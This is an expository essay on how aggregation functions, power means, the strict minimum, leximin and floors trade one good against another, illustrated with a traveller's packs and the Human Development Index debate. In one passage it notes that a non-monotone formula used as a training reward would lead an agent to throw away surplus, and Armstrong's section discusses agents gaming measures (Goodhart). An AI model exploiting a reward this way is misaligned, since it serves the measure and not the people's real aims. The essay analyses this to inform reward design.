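When no single index is clearly right, Welsch suggests computing many and seeing how often they agree. For the traveller's packs, we can work out the result for every ratio between the goods. Suppose a labelled day of water counts as w days of food. Packs A, B and C then score min(12, 2w), min(5, 5w) and min(8, 4w). B is best when w is below 1.25, C when it is between 1.25 and 4, and A when it is above 4. A traveller who is confident that w lies between 0.8 and 1.2 can take B without settling on an exact value.

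## Choosing how far one good may make up for another

A designer who finds the sum too permissive can choose from a continuous range of functions between the sum and the strict minimum, all of which allow some compensation. Choosing one can be as simple as choosing a number. The number means little by itself, so it helps to work out which exchanges it would lead an agent to accept.

### From the sum to the minimum

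The best-known functions in this range are the power means. For two goods in amounts x and y, the formula is

M_r = ((x^r + y^r)/2)^(1/r), where r is at most 1.

We raise each amount to the power r, take the average, and then raise that average to the power 1/r. Because of the last step, (5, 5) scores 5 whatever r is. When r is 1, the score is the ordinary average, which ranks bundles the same way as their sum. When r is 0.5, the score ranks bundles the same way as √x + √y, the function under which the scientist kept up a little music.

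The formula doesn't work at r = 0, where 1/r is undefined, but the scores approach a limit as r approaches zero. For very small r, x^r is approximately 1 + r ln x. The average of x^r and y^r is then about 1 + rz, where z is the average of ln x and ln y. Raising 1 + rz to the power 1/r gives approximately e^z, which equals √(xy). This is the geometric mean, and it ranks bundles in the same order as the product xy.

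At the other end of the range, suppose that y is the smaller amount. Taking y outside the brackets gives

M_r = y × ((1 + (x/y)^r)/2)^(1/r).

As r goes to minus infinity, (x/y)^r shrinks to zero because x/y is greater than 1. The rest of the expression then behaves like (1/2)^(1/r), which tends to 1. The limit is therefore y, the strict minimum of x and y.

The table shows the scores of the desert traveller's three packs, A (12, 2), B (5, 5) and C (8, 4).

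| r | Elasticity of substitution | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 7 | 5 | 6 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.95 | 5 | 5.83 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 4.90 | 5 | 5.66 | C |
| −1 | 0.5 | 3.43 | 5 | 5.33 | C |
| −2 | 0.33 | 2.79 | 5 | 5.06 | C |
| −3 | 0.25 | 2.52 | 5 | 4.85 | B |
| minus infinity | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | B |

The choice switches from A to C at about r = 0.43 and from C to B at about r = −2.25. A traveller who wants to allow some compensation between goods, but not too much, will therefore take C and doesn't need to choose an exact value of r.

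Along an indifference curve, x^r + y^r stays constant. A small gain in x changes this total by rx^(r−1) per unit, and a small loss of y changes it by ry^(r−1) per unit in the other direction. The two changes cancel when the agent gives up (y/x)^(1−r) units of y for each unit of x, so this is the marginal rate of substitution. In pack A, y/x is 1/6, so at the margin a day of food is worth a full day of water when r is 1, about 0.41 days when r is 0.5, a sixth of a day when r is 0, and a thirty-sixth of a day when r is −1.

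The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio y/x that goes with a one per cent change in the marginal rate. The marginal rate is the ratio raised to the power 1 − r, so the ratio is the marginal rate raised to the power 1/(1 − r). The elasticity is therefore 1/(1 − r) at every bundle, which is why economists call these constant elasticity of substitution functions.

The elasticity also describes how an agent responds to prices. For r below 1, a shopper does best where the marginal rate equals the relative price. If the price of food doubles while the price of water stays the same, the shopper's ratio of water to food quadruples when r is 0.5, doubles when r is 0, rises by about 41% when r is −1, and doesn't change under the strict minimum.

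### How much a surplus can make up for

We can also ask how much food a pack needs, with less than five days of water, to be as good as (5, 5).

| r | 4 days of water | 3 days | 2 days | 1 day | No water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 20 |
| 0 | 6.25 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 25 | never |
| −1 | 6.7 | 15 | never | never | never |
| −3 | 13.9 | never | never | never | never |
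| minus infinity | never | never | never | never | never |

When r is above zero, enough food makes up even for having no water. When r is exactly zero, enough food makes up for any shortage of water except a total one. When r is below zero, no quantity of food is enough if water falls to a certain level above zero, because the score can never exceed 2^(−1/r) times the scarce good. For r = −1 this limit is twice the scarce good, so a pack with 2.5 days of water or less can't match (5, 5), however much food it holds. For r = −3 the limit is 1.26 times the scarce good, so the pack needs almost four days of water.

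A designer who thinks that no amount of one good can make up for certain shortages of another therefore needs a negative r, but it need not be very negative. At r = −1, the agent still trades one good for another when it has similar amounts of both. For example, it would accept 6.7 days of food and four days of water in place of five days of each.

To make one good count for more, we can replace the plain average of x^r and y^r with a weighted one, wx^r + (1 − w)y^r. This multiplies the marginal rate by w/(1 − w) at every bundle. However, the weights matter less as r falls. As r tends to −∞, the score tends to min(x, y) for any w between 0 and 1, because a weight raised to the power 1/r tends to 1. When r is very negative, a designer who wants to protect one good therefore has to change the scale used to measure it.

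### Two smooth minimums

A power mean with a very negative r is one kind of smooth minimum. Two others are built from exponentials, but only one of those two always increases when the amount of any good increases.

The log-sum-exp form is −ln(e^(−x) + e^(−y)). The scarcer good has the larger exponential, so it has most of the influence on the score. The packs score 2.00, 4.31 and 3.98, so B ranks first, as it does under the strict minimum. Adding more of either good reduces the sum inside the logarithm and raises the score, so every Pareto improvement counts, if only slightly.

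Under this form, the marginal rate of substitution is e^(−(x−y)), so it depends on the gap between the goods, whereas under a power mean it depends on their ratio. A traveller with pack C has four more days of food than water, and would give up water at a rate of about 26 minutes' worth per extra day of food. The rate is the same at (104, 100), even though the traveller has plenty of both there and a power mean with a moderate r would treat them as almost balanced.

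The log-sum-exp form also depends on the unit, even when both goods share it. If we measure food and water in weeks, the scores are 0.07, 0.02 and 0.12, so C comes first and B last. Measuring in weeks divides every power mean by seven, which does not change its ranking. We can correct the log-sum-exp form by including a sharpness k, as in −ln(e^(−kx) + e^(−ky))/k, and adjusting k whenever the unit changes. An unlimited surplus of one good can then raise the score of a balanced bundle by at most 0.69/k. The form does work for zero and negative amounts, which a power mean cannot always handle.

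The formula that Armstrong writes down for generosity and reading is a weighted average of the two amounts. With equal importance for both goods, the weights are proportional to e^(−x) and e^(−y), so the scarcer good gets the larger weight. If d is the surplus x − y, the weight on x is 1/(1 + e^d), and the score simplifies to

y + d/(1 + e^d).

Extra food raises the amount that goes into the average but lowers the weight given to food. The larger amount has more effect at first, so the score rises until the surplus d reaches about 1.28, where e^d(d − 1) = 1, and then falls back towards y. A pack of (5, 5) scores 5, (6.28, 5) scores 5.28, and (9, 5) scores only 5.07. An agent with the (9, 5) pack could raise its score to 5.28 by throwing away almost three days of food.

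This is the same fault as in Kauppinen's original formula, which could lower a life's score when one capacity improved. Here the loss is never more than 0.28, and it shrinks as the sharpness increases. But even a small loss is enough to make an agent discard a surplus if doing so has no downside, and using the formula as a training reward would encourage the same behaviour. Armstrong can make sure that he does some of each without this penalty, which the log-sum-exp form avoids.

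### A change in the Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index since 1990. The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person into one score for each country. UNDP puts each of the three on a scale from 0 to 1, using fixed minimums and maximums and taking the logarithm of income first. The index was the arithmetic mean of the three (r = 1) until 2010 and has been their geometric mean (r = 0) since then.

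UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) use Benin as an example. It scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515. The arithmetic mean would be 0.525 and the minimum 0.396.

UNDP also used a geometric mean within the education score in 2010, but it now takes the arithmetic mean of the schooling that adults have had and the schooling that children can expect. Its reason is that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get all their children into school. A single index can thus allow full compensation between two closely related measures and less between the broader goods they belong to.

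Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), two UNDP officials, explain the 2010 change in *Measuring Wellbeing*. They argue that some compensation is realistic, since a person with a disability that makes communication hard can communicate better with more education or money. But education is of little use to someone who is starving. They settled on an elasticity of one as a compromise, and acknowledge that many other values would have been compromises too. They preferred one because the rankings then don't depend on the units, but that doesn't show that it is the right amount of compensation between health and income.

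Rodríguez, then head of research at the office that produces the index, gives a more direct argument in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He says a country that has just been through a health crisis, such as an HIV epidemic, should put more emphasis on health than it otherwise would. The arithmetic mean rules this out, because a given improvement in health adds the same amount however poor health already is.

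### Fifty-one cents for a year of life

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked out what the new formula implied about exchanges between income and longer life. Let L be life expectancy and Y income per person, with minimums L₀ and Y₀, which were 20 years and $163 in 2010. An extra year raises the health score by a proportion 1/(L − L₀), and an extra dollar raises the income score by a proportion 1/(Y ln(Y/Y₀)). Under the geometric mean, equal proportional changes cancel out, so the income that makes up for losing a year of life expectancy is

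Y ln(Y/Y₀)/(L − L₀).

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, found that the index valued an extra year of life in Zimbabwe at $0.51 of annual income per person, less than 0.3% of the average income there. A policy that shortened lives in Zimbabwe by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore count as progress. The next lowest value was $5.51, for Liberia, and in the richest countries it was about $9,000. The highest value was over 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed only 460-fold.

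Part of this gap comes from the logarithm of income, which the old index already used. Under the arithmetic mean with the same minimums and maximums, a year of life would be worth about a tenth of average income in every country, or roughly $18 in Zimbabwe. The gap between the richest and poorest countries would then be 460-fold, the same as the gap in income. The geometric mean makes it about 37 times larger.

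The valuation also depends on the minimum income, Y₀. Zimbabwe's income of $176 was barely above it, so the logarithm of Y/Y₀ was only 0.08. If the minimum had been $100, the value of a year would have been about seven times as high, though still under $4. Ravallion accepts that other bounds would have made the valuations less sensitive to the new formula. But he finds that the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries, and that the new bounds alone would not have caused the large fall in poor countries.

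*Recasting Human Development Measures*, a critique by the economist Sudhir Anand (2018), reports another of Ravallion's calculations. He asked how Zimbabwe, with a score of 0.14, could catch up with the next lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo, at 0.24. If its income and schooling stayed the same, Zimbabwe would need a life expectancy of 154 years. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the income, schooling and health scores, so raising it by a factor of 1.7 through health alone requires the health score to rise about fivefold.

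Rodríguez replies that the index measures people's capabilities (their opportunities to lead the kinds of life they might choose), not the value of anything. He takes the enormous ratio to show only that extra income adds very little to capabilities in rich countries. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), Ravallion answers that UNDP changed the formula because it disliked the old trade-offs, so it cannot treat the new ones as irrelevant.

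Ravallion's argument is stronger than Rodríguez's. Even if we treat the index as a measure of capabilities, it implies that people in Zimbabwe would have more opportunities if they earned 52 cents more a year and lived a year less. Rodríguez's point about rich countries doesn't make that more plausible.

Anand would go back to the arithmetic mean. He objects that under the geometric mean an extra year of life adds less to the index in a poor country than in a rich one with the same schooling and life expectancy, which he thinks violates everyone's equal claim to life. He also points out that scores of (0.5, 0.4, 0) have a geometric mean of zero, which stays at zero if the first score rises to 0.8, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Klugman and Kovacevic accept that this happens, and conclude that the minimums should be levels below which a society could not survive.

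Anand's objection about extra years concerns the size of the gains in the index. If we took the logarithm of the geometric mean, countries would keep the same order, but an extra year would add the same amount at every level of income. Ravallion's dollar figures would not change, because they depend only on which combinations of health and income score equally. The size of the gains matters when people use the index to compare progress over time, as they often do. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026), for example, reports a global rise of 0.001 in 2025, a fifth of the yearly average between 1999 and 2019.

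Ravallion agrees that the old index allowed too much compensation. He would replace it with one devised by Satya Chakravarty, which gives each of the three measures diminishing returns and then adds them up, much as √x + √y does. Zambrano (2017), in *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's indices imply more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but rank countries less sensibly. He traces the problems to particular axioms behind each method and shows how to build an index without them.

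The odd trade-offs are also easy to miss in the published scores. The index valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents, but readers could not have learned this by comparing scores under the new and old formulas. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one. Rodríguez considers this difference minor, while Ravallion replies that the scores of many individual countries in the region fell considerably.

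### Asking which exchanges are acceptable

Few people have an opinion about r, but most can say whether they would accept a particular exchange. Questions about such exchanges work best when the bundles are lopsided. A pack with four days of water needs 6 days of food to be as good as (5, 5) if r = 1, and 6.7 days if r = −1, and many people couldn't tell such packs apart. A pack with two days of water needs 8 days of food if r = 1, while no amount of food is enough if r = −1.

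Separating the weights from r takes at least two questions. Suppose someone divides their free time between reading and volunteering, and we have already decided to count an hour of one as equal to an hour of the other. We first ask at what rate they would exchange one for the other in a month with six hours of each. Here y/x is 1, so r has no effect on the marginal rate and the answer depends only on the weights. If they would exchange hour for hour, the weights are equal.

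We then ask at what rate the person would give up volunteering for a little more reading in a month with twelve hours of reading and three of volunteering. A rate of 30 minutes of volunteering per hour of reading implies that r is 0.5, 15 minutes implies that r is 0, and about four minutes implies that r is −1.

A third question, about 40 hours of reading and ten of volunteering, can test whether a power mean is suitable. The proportions are the same as before, so a power mean implies the same rate. If the person is now less willing to give up volunteering, the size of the gap may matter more to them than the ratio, as in the log-sum-exp form. If they are more willing, they may mainly want to protect the first few hours of volunteering, and a required amount might then express their view better than any value of r.

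These answers come from a few bundles, and the agent may face many others. So before adopting a function, the designer should calculate the exchanges it implies at the poorest and most lopsided bundles the agent is likely to meet, and show these exchanges to the people whose values the function is meant to represent. Ravallion (2011) writes that if UNDP really thinks economic growth is the overriding issue for Zimbabwe, it should argue for that openly and not leave it as a side effect of the formula.

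Zambrano's result is a reason to also show people some complete rankings, since they may approve of every exchange and still reject the function's ranking of the options. They then have to decide which judgement they trust more, and the designer can't settle that for them by adjusting r.

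## What the strict minimum forbids and what it allows

A designer who wants to stop gains in one good from making up for losses in another might have the agent maximise the strict minimum. An agent with (2, 1000) would then refuse (1.9, 1,000,000) and any other bundle with less than 2 of either good. But the strict minimum protects each good only down to the level of the scarcest one, so the agent would accept any bundle with at least 2 of each, including (2, 2), which has 998 fewer units of the second good.

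### Wasting and spending the surplus

An agent that maximises the minimum is indifferent between (2, 1000) and (2, 2), since both score 2. It has no reason to destroy the surplus or to save it. For example, if its surplus food caught fire, it wouldn't go to any trouble to put the fire out. Its choice between tied options may depend on something as trivial as which comes first in a list.

If the scarce good runs out, the agent has no reason to keep anything else, because (0, 1000) and (0, 0) both score zero. That may be reasonable for a traveller without water, whose food is no longer much use. But it would also mean that knowledge and health add nothing to the life of a person without friends.

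The agent also prefers (2.01, 2.01) to (2, 1000), so it would give up 997.99 units of the second good for a hundredth of a unit of the first. It would still accept the trade if the gain were a millionth of a unit and the loss a billion units. The strict minimum therefore doesn't let any surplus make up for a loss of the scarce good, but it lets the slightest gain in the scarce good make up for losing the whole surplus.

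*On non-Pareto efficiency* (Kaliszewski, 2024) ranks the top twenty countries in the 2022 Human Development Index by several functions, including the strict minimum. Switzerland and Sweden tie under the minimum because the lowest score for each is 0.9203, in education, even though Switzerland scores higher on health (0.9844 to 0.9690) and income (0.9828 to 0.9517). The United Kingdom ranks above both because its lowest score is 0.9236. That lead of 0.0033 outweighs Switzerland's leads over it of about 0.05 in health and 0.06 in income.

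Adding a small multiple of the sum to the minimum makes the surplus count. If the multiple is 0.1, (2, 1000) scores 102.2, while (2, 2) scores 2.4 and (2.01, 2.01) scores 2.41. An extra unit of the scarce good adds 1.1 to the score and an extra unit of the surplus good adds 0.1, so the agent gives up at most eleven units of surplus for one of the scarce good. However, enough surplus can make up for any shortage. Sixty days of food with no water scores 6, the same as five days of each. With a smaller multiple, it takes more food to make up for having no water, but some amount is always enough.

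The power mean with r = −1 does better here because it counts every Pareto improvement as a gain and still limits how much one good can compensate for another. It prefers (2, 1000) to any balanced bundle with less than about 3.99 of each good. Its exchange rates can still be extreme. At (2, 1000), the agent would trade the surplus good for the scarce one at a rate of 250,000 to 1, though only in very small exchanges.

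Kaliszewski is more interested in negative multiples, which penalise surplus. With three scores and a multiple of −1/3, the formula is the minimum minus the average. The United Kingdom then comes second and Norway twelfth, although Norway scores higher on health, education and income. Kaliszewski accepts such results as part of rewarding balance. A designer who thinks a Pareto improvement should never lower the score must keep the multiple at zero or above.

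### Breaking ties with leximin

Leximin compares the smallest amounts first, then the next smallest if those tie, and so on. It ranks (2, 1000) above (2, 2), and Switzerland above Sweden. Every Pareto improvement now counts as better, so an agent that follows leximin has a reason to save its surplus from the fire.

But leximin agrees with the strict minimum whenever the smallest amounts differ, so it still ranks (2.01, 2.01) above (2, 1000), and the United Kingdom above Switzerland. With three or more goods, it can also sacrifice a large amount of one good for a tiny gain in another when the smallest amounts tie. It ranks (1, 2.01, 2.01) above (1, 2, 1000) because the second-smallest amount is a hundredth of a unit larger, even though the third is almost a thousand units smaller.

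Leximin's ranking can also change abruptly. It ranks (2.001, 2.001) above (2, 1000), and would do the same for any bundle with even slightly more than 2 of each good, but it ranks (2, 2) below (2, 1000). An error in the last decimal place can therefore decide whether the agent keeps a large surplus or gives it up.

If amounts can be any real number, no aggregation function reproduces leximin. Suppose one did. For every number m, it would score (m, m + 1) higher than (m, m), so some fraction would lie between the two scores. A larger m would give two scores that are both higher than these, and so a different fraction. There would then be at least as many fractions as real numbers, which is false. An aggregation function can reproduce leximin when amounts come in fixed steps. For two goods in whole numbers from 0 to 1000, for example, 1001 times the smaller amount plus the larger amount ranks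 every bundle as leximin does.

### Conditions that lead to the minimum

Economists have identified the general conditions, or axioms, that single out the minimum and leximin. They usually use one number for each person's welfare. The mathematics is the same when each number is an amount of a good, but some of the reasons for accepting the axioms differ.

The economist Peter Hammond proposed the best-known of these conditions. Take two people, and suppose a change helps the worse-off one, harms the better-off one, leaves them in the same order and affects nobody else. Under Hammond's equity condition, the result is at least as good as before, however large the harm. Hammond showed in 1976 that leximin is the only ranking that meets this condition, treats everyone alike and ranks every Pareto improvement as better (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013, *A characterization of maximin*).

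Suppose we accept Hammond's condition and treat all the goods alike. If we require only that more of every good is better and that the ranking is continuous (without jumps like leximin's), the strict minimum is the only ranking left. We therefore have to choose between counting every improvement and avoiding jumps.

With two goods, the equity condition more or less amounts to the conclusion, since it directly ranks (2.01, 2.02) at least as high as (2, 1000). With more goods, its consequences are easier to miss. Starting from (2, 1000, 1000), we can raise the first good slightly and lower the second to reach (2.01, 2.03, 1000). We can then raise the first again and lower the third to reach (2.02, 2.03, 2.03). Neither step makes things worse under the condition, so a gain of 0.02 in one good makes up for losing almost all of the other two. The same method works for a hundred goods if the steps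 are small enough.

Hammond's condition may not even promote equality. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). The condition favours the first, but the Gini index and several other common measures rate it as more unequal, because the second-lowest person has fallen far behind the top two. Bosmans and Ooghe find that a weaker condition is enough to single out the strict minimum. The weaker condition applies only when one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off, both before and after the change. Such a change always reduces inequality, but the condition still puts no limit on how much the others may lose.

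One reason to accept a condition like Hammond's is that a person at the bottom may have a claim on those above, but goods have no claims on each other. If food is scarce and music plentiful, any reason to put food first has to come from what food does for somebody, and that reason may weaken once there is enough food. Treating all alike is also a more natural requirement for people than for goods. For goods, it means that (2, 5) is as good as (5, 2), which is reasonable only if the designer has already put both goods on a suitable scale.

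Another argument for leximin supposes that we can say which of two people is better off but cannot compare the sizes of their gains and losses. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, add the familiar requirements that a ranking must treat people alike, rank every Pareto improvement as better, compare two options without considering other options, and ignore anyone whom the choice does not affect. When two people's interests conflict, such a ranking must either always favour the worse off or always favour the better off.

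The result makes sense because a rule with no measure of the size of losses cannot make an exception for large ones. If we rule out always favouring the better off, only leximin remains. If we can compare gains and losses but not levels, similar requirements lead to maximising the sum. A designer who has only rough grades for each good might therefore have some reason to use leximin, but one who can tell that a loss of 998 units is large does not have to ignore it.

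*Min, Max, and Sum* (Segal and Sobel, 2001) uses a condition called partial separability, which both the minimum and the sum meet. If two options have the same amount of some good, changing that shared amount may turn a preference between them into a tie, but it must not reverse the preference. Suppose a traveller is choosing between two packs. The first has three days of food and five of water, the second has four days of each, and both have ten days of firewood. Under the strict minimum, the second pack is better, by 4 to 3. If both packs have only two days of firewood, they tie at 2, but no shared amount of firewood makes the first pack better.

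For three or more goods, and under some further assumptions, the condition allows only three kinds of score: the minimum, the maximum and a sum u(x₁) + u(x₂) + … in which u is an increasing function. As restated in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology* (2022), the theorem also assumes that the ranking is complete, consistent and continuous, never falls when all the goods increase, treats the goods alike, and meets a technical condition called comonotonic flatness.

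A designer can meet Segal and Sobel's condition without accepting either the plain sum or the strict minimum. If u is the square root, the sum of u(x) over the goods favours balance. If u(x) is −1/x, the sum ranks bundles as the power mean with r = −1 does, and if u(x) is −e^(−x), it ranks them as the log-sum-exp form does.

The theorem excludes the minimum plus a tenth of the sum. With ten days of firewood, that formula gives 5.5 to a pack with three days of food and twelve of water, and 5.8 to one with four days of each. With one day of firewood, the scores are 2.6 and 1.9, so the preference reverses. Whether this is a fault depends on the goods. If firewood affects how much food and water are worth, there is no obvious reason to rule out its affecting the choice between the packs. An earlier version of Segal and Sobel's paper (2000) also covered combinations of the minimum, the maximum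 and the sum.

### Many small gains against one large loss

Some people find the minimum attractive because they don't think many trivial gains can outweigh one serious loss. T. M. Scanlon's example is a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, in great pain, while millions watch a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

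This refusal can require us to give full priority to the worst off, even when a tiny gain for them means large losses for any number of other people. *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices* (Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) shows that this follows if we also accept replication invariance, which says that the ranking of two options should stay the same if we copy everyone in both the same number of times.

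In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne illustrate the argument with 500 people, of whom 100 start with 0 units and 400 start with 200 each. Suppose it is always an improvement to give one of the worst off at least 2 units if each of the best off loses no more than 1. We raise one poor person from 0 to 3 and take 1 unit from each of the 400 rich people. After we do this for all 100 poor people, the poor have 3 units each and the rich have 100 each. Each step was an improvement, so the start cannot be better than the end, even though the poor have gained 300 units in total and the rich have lost 40,000.

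The 500 people can be divided into a hundred identical groups of five, each of which has gone from (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) to (3, 100, 100, 100, 100). Many people would say this change is for the worse in a single group, because four people lose 100 each so that one can gain 3. By replication invariance, it must then be worse for all hundred groups together, which contradicts the previous result.

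We can avoid this result by dropping any one of the assumptions. Leximin drops the judgement about the group of five. A sum drops the ban on adding up small gains, even if it gives extra weight to the worse off. The geometric Gini drops replication invariance. It multiplies the largest number by 1, the next by 2, the next by 4 and so on, so (2, 4, 6) scores 6 + 8 + 8 = 22. The smallest number has more weight than all the others together. This rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but duplicating each number reverses the ranking, with (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10) by 75 to 66.

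A rule can also give up consistency between choices. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel suggest comparing options two at a time and choosing the one whose strongest individual complaint is weaker. Fleurbaey and colleagues measure a complaint by how much the square root of a person's benefit falls short of what it would be in the other option. On that measure, (1, 1, 15) beats (1, 0, 17), which beats (0, 0, 25), which beats (1, 1, 15). An agent that followed this rule could keep cycling through the three options.

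One requirement is that large gains for some fixed number of people, such as a thousand, always outweigh one person's small loss. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, shows that this conflicts with protecting the worst off from many trivial gains, even without replication invariance. The two are compatible if the large gains have to go to a fixed share of the population, such as nine-tenths, but adding replication invariance brings the conflict back.

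Fleurbaey and Tungodden's dilemma depends on being able to add more and more people, so it has little force for a short, fixed list of goods. With only two goods, √x + √y can satisfy both sides of the dilemma. Any gain in the scarce good justifies a small enough loss of the surplus good, and a large enough gain in the surplus good justifies a small enough loss of the scarce one. The geometric Gini is also easier to defend if nobody is going to copy the list. The dilemma returns if the objective has hundreds of entries, as it might if a designer counted each day's health as a separate good.

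### Averaging over what might be valuable

Some designers instead propose the minimum as a precaution for an agent that is unsure which of several utility functions, or ways of scoring outcomes, captures what people value. The agent would maximise the lowest score that any candidate function gives. Armstrong argues against this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* and defends averaging the scores, weighted by each candidate's probability. The Goodhart problem in the title is that an agent may do well on a measure while neglecting what the measure was meant to capture.

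Armstrong considers three kinds of variable. Some are simply valuable, and more of one can make up for less of another. Some are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and the valuable ones count for nothing if a necessary one falls below zero. Others, such as suffering on a scale where lower is worse, become disastrous if they go far below zero. The agent has a list of possible variables of each kind but does not know which of them really matter. Each candidate function is one guess, with the form

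(sum of valuable variables) × (1 if no necessary variable is negative, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the dangerous variables v).

Suppose two of ten variables are necessary, and every guess about which two is equally likely. Each variable is then necessary in a fifth of the guesses, so letting one go negative lowers the average value of the first part of the formula by a fifth. An agent maximising the average may accept this loss in return for a large enough gain elsewhere. Under the minimum, that part of the score falls to zero, because the variable is necessary in at least one guess. The same would happen if only one of a trillion trillion variables were necessary.

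Maximising the minimum can also make the agent reckless. Suppose the valuable variables add up to 1000 and one possibly necessary variable is already negative. If we ignore the dangerous variables, the lowest candidate score is then zero. The agent would cut the total from 1000 to 1 for a one-in-a-billion chance of making that variable positive, because even a tiny chance of a positive minimum is better than none. An agent that maximised the average would refuse, because the average would fall from 800 to about 0.8. This is like exchanging (2, 1000) for (2.01, 2.01), except that the agent gets a remote chance of a gain instead of a small, certain one.

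Armstrong also argues more generally that anyone who prefers the minimum presumably thinks the average would go badly wrong in some cases. If they can describe those cases, they can judge how bad the outcomes would be and change the candidate functions or their probabilities to match. The improved average then avoids the problem and can still weigh it against other gains. A theorem limiting the damage that the minimum can do would also help to design a better average.

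Armstrong admits that he has not fully proved this, and that he compared a carefully built average with a quickly built minimum. A more careful minimum would account for likely trade-offs and start to look like his average. He allows that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, in which case the cruder minimum might be safer in practice. But he thinks the average is probably safer, because the minimum has definite failures.

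The argument is convincing when a designer can say what she is worried about, but weaker when she distrusts her probabilities without knowing which way they are wrong, since she then has nothing specific to correct. The average also has weaknesses. Armstrong finds that a wrong estimate of how many variables matter usually does little harm, but classing a necessary variable as merely valuable can be disastrous, because the agent may then trade it away. Neither rule protects a good that is missing from every candidate.

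Armstrong's argument also allows limits on how far one good can make up for another. In each of his candidate functions, no amount of the valuable variables makes up for a negative value of a necessary one. A designer who thinks that food and water cannot replace each other could include a candidate that scores outcomes by min(x, y) and average it with the others. Armstrong objects to taking the minimum across candidates, which is a separate decision from using a minimum within one.

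### When an adversary picks the worst case

A commenter on Armstrong's post raises a case where the average seems to fail. A driver has to cross ground where an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. If the driver can estimate the chance of a mine at each place, the average is enough. But the opponent tries to maximise the chance that the vehicle sets one off, so the driver has to consider how the opponent will respond to the route the driver is likely to choose.

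Suppose there are two roads and the opponent has one mine. A vehicle sets off a mine 90% of the time on the narrow north road and 30% of the time on the wide south road. A driver who thinks the mine is equally likely to be on either road estimates the risk at 45% going north and 15% going south, and always goes south. An opponent who expects this puts the mine on the south road, and the risk is 30%. If the driver instead chooses at random, going north a quarter of the time, the risk is 22.5% wherever the mine is. No other plan has a lower maximum risk.

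Armstrong could reply that the driver only needs better probabilities. The opponent's best plan is to mine the north road a quarter of the time, which makes the risk 22.5% on both roads. A driver who believed this would no longer insist on going south. This is fair, but the driver finds these probabilities by working out the worst case. The driver must also go north exactly a quarter of the time to keep the opponent from gaining an advantage. Comparing average risks gives no reason to do so, since the two roads are equally risky.

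The landmine case depends on an opponent who wants the agent to fail and can anticipate its behaviour. Uncertainty about values usually involves no such opponent. For example, whether conscious minds are necessary for a good future does not depend on which answer would harm the agent most. An opponent could matter if someone with an interest in the outcome supplied the agent's evidence about what people value. Even then, the agent should consider only the deceptions that person could manage, just as the driver can take account of how many mines the opponent has.

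The presence of an adversary can sometimes justify taking the minimum over the goods themselves. If a burglar will find and try the weaker of two doors, a house is only as secure as that door, and a better lock on the other one adds nothing. If the burglar picks a door at random, a better lock on either door helps.

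## Using priorities and floors instead of a minimum

An agent can refuse to trade water for food without maximising a minimum. It can put water first and compare food only when two packs hold the same amount of water. This is called lexicographic priority, because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The agent can also require at least a certain amount of water, called a floor, and choose the pack with the most food among those that meet it. The table applies some of these rules to the desert traveller's packs, which hold (12, 2), (5, 5) and (8, 4) days of food and water.

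| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Water first, then food | B |
| Food first, then water | A |
| Most food with at least 2 days of water | A |
| Most food with at least 4 days of water | C |
| Most food with at least 5 days of water | B |
| Most food with at least 6 days of water | no pack qualifies |

Putting water first leads to pack B, and so does the strict minimum, but the two rules don't always lead to the same pack. If the shop also sold a pack of (0, 6), a traveller who put water first would buy it and set out with no food. A traveller who maximised the minimum would not buy it, because its minimum is zero.

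### Counting advantages without measuring them

The best-known definition of a preference without compensation comes from *Noncompensatory Preferences*, by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1976). On this definition, a preference is noncompensatory if the comparison between any two options depends only on which goods favour each one, not on how large the advantages are. In symbols, let P(x, y) be the set of goods that favour x over y. If P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), then the agent prefers x to y exactly when it prefers z to w.

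Priority to water fits this definition, because the bundle with more water wins however small the difference, but the strict minimum does not. The bundle (5, 5) has less food and more water than (12, 2), and it wins because its minimum is 5 rather than 2. The bundle (1, 5) also has less food and more water than (2, 4), but it loses because its minimum is 1 rather than 2. A rule that depended only on the pattern of advantages would have to give the same answer in both comparisons.

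The minimum also fails Fishburn's definition at an earlier step. Under that definition, a good favours an option only if the agent would prefer that option's amount of the good whatever amounts of the other goods the options share. An agent that maximises the minimum does not always prefer five days of water to four, since the two tie when there is only one day of food. Strictly, then, no good ever favours any option, and the definition would require the agent to be indifferent between all packs. A designer who reads that a method is "noncompensatory" should check what the word means there, because the minimum ignores only the size of a surplus, while Fishburn's definition also ignores the size of a shortage.

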